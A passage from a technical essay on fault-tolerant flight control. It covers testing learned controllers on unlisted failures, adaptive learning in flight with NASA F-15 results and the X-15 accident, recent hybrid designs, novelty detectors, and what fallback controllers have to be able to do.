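Engineers can withhold known failures from a controller's training and use them as tests, since they cannot test it on failures that nobody has described yet. With 20 types of failure, they could train the controller on 19, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each type. The results give some idea of how the controller would do on the next new type.

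In such an experiment, each failure type counts as one trial, however many times the engineers fly it. If the controller survives all 20 types, then by the rule of three, up to about 14% of new types could still defeat it. In Giral and colleagues' tests, all seven failures were new to the policy that trained without changes, and it lost the aircraft in one of them. Although there were 700 flights, one fatal type in seven is compatible with anything from under 1% to 58% of new types being fatal. These figures also assume that unlisted failures resemble listed ones. They probably don't, since failures tend to be missing from lists because they are hard to imagine or model.

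A physical argument is more promising. Different causes can have the same effects on an aircraft, and a policy trained on one of these causes is then prepared for the others. Engineers who describe failures by their effects on the aircraft's derivatives, sensor readings and available controls can therefore cover causes that nobody has thought of, and can verify the policy over whole ranges of those effects.

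A training set can therefore cover an unlisted cause of failure, but only if the cause's effects are on the list, and the checks described here would not reveal a missing effect. For example, if the list omits the link between pitch and roll that wing loss creates, training will not prepare a policy for it, however carefully the other effects and their proportions are chosen.

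## Can learning in flight or a fallback controller make up for missing scenarios?

When a training set omits an effect, such as the link between pitch and roll after wing loss, engineers can still let the controller learn it in flight. Alternatively, they can add a monitor that detects unfamiliar conditions and switches to a simpler controller.

The best argument for using neither learning in flight nor a fallback controller is that engineers can test a fixed controller in millions of simulated failures and know that the same controller will fly. Some fixed controllers also infer a fault from recent motion, so they can change their behaviour considerably without changing their weights.

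Learning in flight needs no list of failures, because it responds to errors in the aircraft's motion whatever the cause. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* mentions a 1984 crash whose cause would not have been on a list of broken parts. The aircraft's wings changed sweep angle without the matching transfer of fuel, and the control system could not cope with the change in stability.

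Hybrid controllers are trained off-line and then make limited adjustments in flight, which is meant to combine the benefits of both methods. A less ambitious approach is to pair a monitor with a fallback controller. The monitor only has to detect that something is unusual, and the fallback can be simple enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly.

### How a controller learns in flight

In the damaged airliner described earlier, each extra degree of angle of attack changed the roll acceleration by about −11 degrees per second squared. Suppose a controller designed for the intact aircraft has to find that number, w\*, in flight. It starts with an estimate w of zero and repeats four steps many times a second:

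1. It calculates the roll rate that a healthy aircraft would have after the pilot's commands.
2. It subtracts this from the measured roll rate to get an error, e.
3. It changes the estimate at the rate dw/dt = g·e·α, where α is the change in angle of attack and g sets the speed of learning.
4. It moves the ailerons to cancel a roll acceleration of w·α.

The multiplication in step 3 links the error to its cause. If the aircraft rolls left (negative e) whenever the nose is up (positive α), the product is negative and w falls towards −11. If the roll errors are unrelated to α, the positive and negative products tend to cancel.

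Suppose ordinary feedback also reduces the error, so that

de/dt = −2e + (w\* − w)·α

This arrangement can be proved stable using the function V = e² + (w\* − w)²/g, which combines the error in the motion with the error in the estimate. Substituting the two rates of change gives dV/dt = −4e², so V cannot rise. The proof assumes that the correction acts without delay, that the ailerons have enough travel, and that w\* stays constant.

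For a steady α, the behaviour depends on

s² + 2s + g·α² = 0

With g = 1 and α = 1 degree, w gets about 90% of the way to −11 in four seconds, while the aircraft picks up about 10 degrees of unwanted bank. With α = 0.1 degrees, the same progress takes about eight minutes. If α is zero, w never changes, because the controller can learn the link only from motion that reveals it.

With several unknown numbers, the motion also has to separate them. If the elevator always moves in proportion to the angle of attack, the computer can't tell which of the two is rolling the aircraft. Any pair of estimates with the right combined effect removes the error, and a wrong pair stops working once the two move differently. Nguyen, in *Robust Optimal Adaptive Control Method with Large Adaptive Gain*, states the requirement, called persistent excitation, roughly as

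(1/T)·∫ΦΦᵀ dt ≥ c·I

Here Φ is the list of inputs, c is a positive number and I is the identity matrix. Over every interval of length T, every combination of the inputs has to vary by at least a certain amount.

Raising g to 100 to speed up learning does not make the error die away any faster when α = 1 degree, and it makes the error swing back and forth 1.6 times a second. Delay makes this much worse. In the example, the slow learner can tolerate a delay of 2.7 seconds, but the fast one becomes unstable with any delay over 0.02 seconds. Burken, Hanson and colleagues report in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that the learned correction on NASA's F-15 reached the flight computer 0.05 to 0.06 seconds late.

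Nguyen warned that such oscillations can also excite motions the model leaves out, such as structural bending. Engineers normally certify a controller partly by its stability margins, which measure how much the loop can change before it becomes unstable. Nguyen noted that engineers had no standard way to calculate these margins for a nonlinear adaptive controller.

### The X-15 accident

An adaptive controller contributed to the loss of an X-15 rocket plane on 15 November 1967. The controller kept its gains as high as it could and lowered them when the control loop began to oscillate. It did not estimate the aircraft's derivatives.

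An electrical disturbance degraded the controls during the climb, and the aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin, but the control system then went into a sustained oscillation and did not reduce the pitch gain as the air grew denser. The pitching became more violent until the aircraft broke up, killing Adams.

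The accident board attributed Adams's initial loss of control to distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo, and found that the electrical disturbance added to his workload. Adaptive control therefore did not start the emergency, but it failed when Adams most needed it. In slides accompanying their paper, Burken and colleagues blame the crash for a decline in adaptive-control research.

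### NASA's F-15 flights

NASA had begun with off-line learning partly because it was easier to verify. Williams-Hayes reports that when the F-15 programme resumed in 2001, the engineers deliberately left the wrong-nozzle error in the pre-trained network to see whether estimation in flight would find it. In the summer of 2003 they flew the estimator but sent its output only to recorders and the control room.

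The first estimate to pass the validity checks arrived about four seconds into the 15-second manoeuvre, which was designed to move each surface separately. Two repeats of the manoeuvre gave closely matching corrections to the pitching moment, but their corrections to the vertical force differed by a factor of about two. The engineers had already cut the number of estimated derivatives from 26 to 13 because the pilot's inputs moved several surfaces together. Even so, the estimator found the error, and in simulation its corrections improved the predicted pitch handling from level two to level one.

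In 2006 the learning began to affect the controls. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, describe a dynamic inversion controller with three added networks, one each for roll, pitch and yaw. The networks' weights W followed a more elaborate version of step 3:

dW/dt = −G·(Z·B + L·|Z|·W)

B is the list of inputs, Z is a signal calculated from the tracking error (with the opposite sign from e above), and G sets the speed of learning. The term with L pulls the weights back towards zero while errors persist. The engineers also capped the weights and made the networks ignore errors below certain thresholds, each set at 120% of the error that a healthy aircraft produced in moderately aggressive flying.

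The flights simulated two kinds of failure. In the first, engineers changed how the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing, responded to angle of attack, which made the aircraft less stable in pitch. In the second, they froze the left stabilator, one half of the movable horizontal tail. A pitch command then produced only half the expected pitching moment and also caused considerable roll.

Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, and also tried to keep a gunsight on it through a 3g turn. These are some of their Cooper-Harper ratings for fine tracking, where lower is better:

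| Failure and task | Pilot | Learning off | Learning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canards moving half as far, the wrong way; formation | A | 3 | 2 |
| Same | B | 4 | 2 |
| Left stabilator frozen in its balanced position; formation | A | 3 | 3 |
| Same | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Left stabilator frozen 2° away; 3g turn | B | 2.5 in pitch, 3 in roll | 6 in both |
| Left stabilator frozen 4° away; 3g turn | A | 4 | 5, or 3 after practice manoeuvres |

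Learning helped when the aircraft lost pitch stability. When a stabilator was frozen, learning sometimes reduced the unwanted roll, but the aircraft became more prone to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and make its swings worse. In one formation flight, Pilot A found that the handling improved significantly after the first 30 seconds, by which time the weights had also changed a great deal. A 30-second delay may be acceptable after a mild failure in cruise, but the simulated airliner that lost part of its wing would have passed 80 degrees of bank within two seconds.

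The ratings are too noisy for precise conclusions. On an earlier flight with the stabilator frozen in its balanced position and the learning off, Pilot A had rated the same task 5 rather than 3. Both pilots had also practised on milder failures first. The controller's ordinary feedback worked reasonably well on its own, which made the networks' contribution hard to measure.

#### Learning that did not settle

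Bosworth analysed larger losses of pitch stability. Without learning, and with the canards moving one and a half times as far as normal in the wrong direction, an 18% fall in the strength of the control loop would have made the aircraft unstable. After a series of training manoeuvres with learning on, it would have taken a 44% fall. This is the strongest result from these flights in favour of on-line learning.

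But the weights did not settle. The pilot repeated a manoeuvre that moved the stick back and forth faster and faster, and one weight reached its limit. The aircraft matched the desired response more closely, but its stability margin at high frequencies fell. The learning law reduced tracking error but did not measure the margin, so it could not respond to the drop until oscillations began. Bosworth warns that gusts or abrupt evasive manoeuvres might affect the learning similarly.

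#### The redesigned network

Burken and colleagues traced much of the trouble with the frozen stabilator to one network input, the output of the ordinary feedback controller. This input and the learning signal both came from the same tracking error, e, so their product, which drove the change in the weight, was roughly proportional to e². In step 3 of the earlier example, errors in opposite directions can cancel, but e² is never negative, so here the weight tended to grow whichever direction the error was in. Delays produced errors that no weight could remove, so the weight kept growing until the aircraft oscillated, and the oscillation made the weight grow faster.

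The engineers removed that input, slowed the learning during large commands, made unused weights decay and redesigned the yaw control. They then tested the new version with the left stabilator frozen in its balanced position. The largest error in roll rate was about 14 degrees per second without learning, about the same or worse with the old networks, and 7 with the new ones. The average rating for fine tracking in formation was 4 without learning, 5 with the old networks and 3 with the new ones.

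A well-designed learner helped with a frozen surface, but its designers had already seen the previous version fail to handle that problem. Bomben and colleagues had found earlier that the amount of tuning required "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". They also had to add explicit connections between pitch and roll before the networks could reduce the unwanted coupling.

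Even if an on-line learner doesn't need a list of failures, its designers must still give it a list of possible corrections. In the airliner example, the controller could learn the effect of wing loss only because its designers had included the product w·α. A network with no connection from pitch to roll could not learn that effect, even over hours of flight.

### Two seconds after the damage

The F-15 flights used failures mild enough for a pilot to evaluate. White and Urnes's simulations were much harsher, giving the controller only two seconds to learn after random damage. It still roughly halved the chance of a crash.

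Werbos explains that the controller used a form of reinforcement learning with a critic whose output showed which way to change each command, so it learned faster than simpler methods that White also tried. The result is impressive because the damage came from a wide range instead of a short list. It doesn't show how many of the remaining crashes any controller could have avoided, or how well a policy trained beforehand on the same damage would have done.

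More recent attempts show how unreliable learning in flight can be. Dally and van Kampen cite an earlier study in which learners replaced conventional controllers in the outer loop of an aircraft's longitudinal control, the part concerned with pitch and altitude. The failure rate was 24%, and they concluded that the method was not yet reliable enough on its own. (Their own off-line training missed its accuracy target far more often, in 74% of attempts. But engineers can discard a bad controller on the ground and train another.)

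### Would broader off-line training be enough?

Werbos was unsure how much learning in flight would add to a controller trained on a good metamodel, his broad simulation of faults. That training would include a network that estimates the aircraft's condition. Before take-off, the controller would already have learned which commands work, which is the slow part. In flight it would only have to recognise the situation, which is much faster.

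Some evidence supports him. When drone policies with fixed weights could infer the fault, they coped with a larger loss of thrust than any in training. In Zongo and Li's tests, extra help in flight made little difference to controllers that were already good. Both results concern faults that mostly called for familiar responses.

The F-15's wrong-nozzle error supports learning in flight, because measurements in flight revealed the error and more training on the same data would only have reproduced it. A metamodel could contain the same kind of mistake.

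A rough calculation shows how much learning in flight might add. Suppose serious faults occur once in 100,000 flight hours and the metamodel represents 95% of them properly. A frozen controller loses the aircraft in 60% of the others, and learning in flight would prevent a third of those losses. The benefit is

0.05 × 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.01

or one aircraft saved per hundred faults, which is one per ten million flight hours. A learner that was always active and caused one crash of a healthy aircraft in ten million hours would cancel the whole benefit. There is therefore a good case for keeping learning off, or tightly limited, until something has gone wrong.

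A fair test of Werbos's argument would train a policy on a wide range of damage, leave out some effects, and compare how well it handles those effects with and without further learning. White and Urnes did not make that comparison in their simulations. The F-15 evidence suggests that learning in flight works best on moderate, lasting errors when there is time to manoeuvre. It is least convincing in the first seconds after severe damage, when a missing scenario is most dangerous.

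Werbos also suggested a hybrid. The on-line learner would start from the policy trained off-line and optimise the output of the critic from that training instead of the simple tracking error. This could help with the weakness Bosworth found. A critic that has learned which states lead to a crash could penalise a command that follows the target closely but leaves too little control in reserve. According to Werbos, S. N. Balakrishnan got enormous improvements this way in simulations of aircraft and missiles after disturbances. The critic would still depend on the kinds of damage included in its training.

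### Recent hybrid designs

Two designs from 2026 keep a conventional controller and limit what the learned part can do.

*Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (Raguse, Kracke and colleagues, 2026) adds corrections to a model-based controller for a small fixed-wing drone. The corrections are based on 12 numbers that change in flight, three for unexpected accelerations and nine for errors in the effects of the controls. A network trained off-line sets how fast each number changes, using the current readings and the three previous sets. The network's weights are fixed, so engineers have in effect trained the adaptation law before take-off.

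The adaptive numbers have upper and lower limits, and a separate safety filter makes the smallest change to the commands needed to keep the aircraft's attitude and rotation rates within set bounds. When the filter blocks a command, the aircraft falls short of its target. The learner could respond as if the shortfall were caused by damage and issue stronger commands, which could easily lead to the kind of runaway growth that occurred on the F-15. Raguse and colleagues prevent this by adjusting the target to allow for the filter's intervention. When they left out that step in simulation, the adaptive numbers grew until they reached their limits.

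The published test is a single simulated flight after 130 million training steps. It doesn't include structural damage, and some of the assumptions would be hard to meet after a wing breaks. The control surfaces have to be able to counter every error in the model. The filter's observer, which estimates unexpected accelerations, also needs a limit on how fast they change. Its lasting error is at most

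(fastest change) / (speed of the observer)

With a top rate of change of 10 degrees per second squared per second and an observer speed of 5 per second, the limit is 2 degrees per second squared. When part of a wing breaks off, the change is almost instantaneous, so the limit may be of little use for the first moments.

In Sayyed and Sinha (2026), in *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control*, a learned policy brings a simulated F-18 fighter out of a spin. The backup is a sliding-mode controller, which pushes hard against any departure from a chosen path of recovery. Their proof of stability requires

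ζ·ε > (largest error from the policy) + (largest disturbance)

where ε is the backup's minimum push and ζ sets how much of it to use. In the main test, ζ was 1 when the error in angle of attack, sideslip or bank exceeded 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees, and 0 otherwise. With ζ at 0 the inequality can't hold, so the proof applies only while the backup is on.

The backup helped most when the policy was only partly trained, reducing both overshoot and chatter (rapid movements of the controls). With a fully trained policy, the combination recovered almost as fast as the policy alone and with less chatter, while the backup alone took about 8 to 10 seconds longer. In 1,000 flights from random starting conditions, the combination consistently reached its target, usually within half a degree in angle of attack. All of these tests used an intact aircraft. The backup calculates its commands from a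 model of the F-18, so damage that changed the effects of the controls would also weaken the backup.

Sayyed and Sinha also describe a supervisor that would detect unfamiliar states and switch to the backup alone. In their reported tests, however, switching responds to tracking error, which is not a reliable sign of an unfamiliar state. Tracking error can be large in familiar conditions, and it can stay small while a damaged wing uses up the last of its aileron travel.

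### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

A novelty detector learns what normal flight data look like and raises an alarm when new data differ too much from them. It needs no examples of failures, so in principle it can detect a failure that nobody anticipated.

Spirkovska, Iverson and Poll (2005), in *Inductive Learning Approaches for Improving Pilot Awareness of Aircraft Faults*, trained monitoring software on 30 minutes of normal flight in a simulator of an airliner similar to a Boeing 757. The software grouped similar moments into clusters and gave each cluster an allowed range for every quantity. During later flights, it found the cluster nearest to the new data and measured how far the data lay outside it.

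The simulated airliner's adaptive controller could compensate for a fault so well that the pilot noticed nothing until a manoeuvre needed more control than the aircraft had left. Spirkovska and colleagues therefore monitored how much the controller was correcting, as well as the pilot's commands. If the aircraft needed a constant sideways correction to fly straight, something was probably wrong.

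Two programs, both trained on examples of failures, used the detector's output to identify the type of fault. Neither labelled any of about 110,000 normal data points as a fault, and both correctly identified at least 94% of the data from stuck surfaces. Weakened surfaces were harder to identify, and one program classified 47% of the data from a weakened right elevator as "no fault". A stuck surface usually needs constant correction, but a weakened one shows up only when the aircraft manoeuvres. The detector therefore needs informative motion, as the on-line learner does.

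The clean record on normal data may not hold outside cruise. The two training pilots flew only in cruise, between 28,000 and 36,000 feet and within a narrow range of speeds, and the study left other phases of flight for later work. A detector that had never trained on a landing might treat every landing as a failure.

Even with good training data, engineers have to choose how unusual a reading must be to set off the alarm. Suppose a detector checks one number each second, and in normal flight that number varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1. One fault raises its average by 4, and a milder fault raises it by 2.

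| Alarm threshold | False alarms | Average time to detect the larger fault | Average time to detect the milder fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Five an hour | About 1 second | 6 seconds |
| 5 | One in 1,000 hours | 6 seconds | 12 minutes |

If real faults occur once in 100,000 hours, even the higher threshold gives about 100 false alarms for every real one. (The figures assume normal random variation and independent checks. Turbulence lasts longer than a second, so real false alarms would tend to come in groups.)

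The F-15 had a simpler monitor, which checked the learning networks' output instead of looking for unfamiliar flight conditions. It allowed small rapid commands and large slow ones, but switched the research system off if a command moved too far too fast. Bomben and colleagues report that the monitor worked well in normal flying but disengaged the system a few times when the pilots flew aggressively. A pilot fighting to control a damaged aircraft may also fly aggressively, so a monitor like this could switch off the adaptation when it is needed.

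### What the fallback has to be able to do

Because most alarms are likely to be false, the fallback has to fly a healthy aircraft safely, and switching to it must not upset the flight. Engineers can test both thoroughly. It is harder for the fallback to meet the other requirement, which is to control an aircraft that, after a real alarm, may no longer match the one it was designed for.

In the tests of seven failures described earlier, a conventional autopilot crashed in 92% of flights with a damaged wing, while the transformer policy crashed in 4%. If a monitor had correctly recognised the damaged wing as unfamiliar and handed control to that autopilot, the crash rate would have risen to as much as 92%. Detecting unfamiliar conditions gives a reason to doubt the learned controller, but it doesn't show that the fallback is more reliable.

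A fallback helps only in situations that it can handle and the main controller can't. If both rely on the healthy aircraft's derivatives or on the same failed sensor, they may well fail together, as the three airspeed readings did on Flight 447. Sayyed and Sinha's sliding-mode controller is a sensible backup for a policy that behaves erratically on an intact F-18, but it might be a poor one if the aircraft has lost half its tail.

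Switching to the fallback can also be dangerous. With the F-15's left stabilator frozen 4 degrees from its balanced position, the right stabilator moved 3 degrees further than normal and each aileron moved more than 5 degrees to keep the aircraft level. A fallback that started from the usual settings would remove those corrections all at once. NASA's engineers ruled out larger stabilator failures because an unexpected return to the standard controller would have jolted the aircraft too much. The flights therefore tested learning only on failures from which the fallback could safely take over.

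Designers can reduce the jolt by starting the fallback from the current positions of the control surfaces and blending it in over a second or two. They can also give it a modest goal, such as keeping the wings level at a speed where the aircraft is still controllable, and leave the flight path and landing until later. But the airliner that lost 28% of its left wing needed 27 degrees of aileron just to fly level, and it rolled whenever its nose came up. To keep that aircraft flying, the fallback would also have to be prepared for wing damage.
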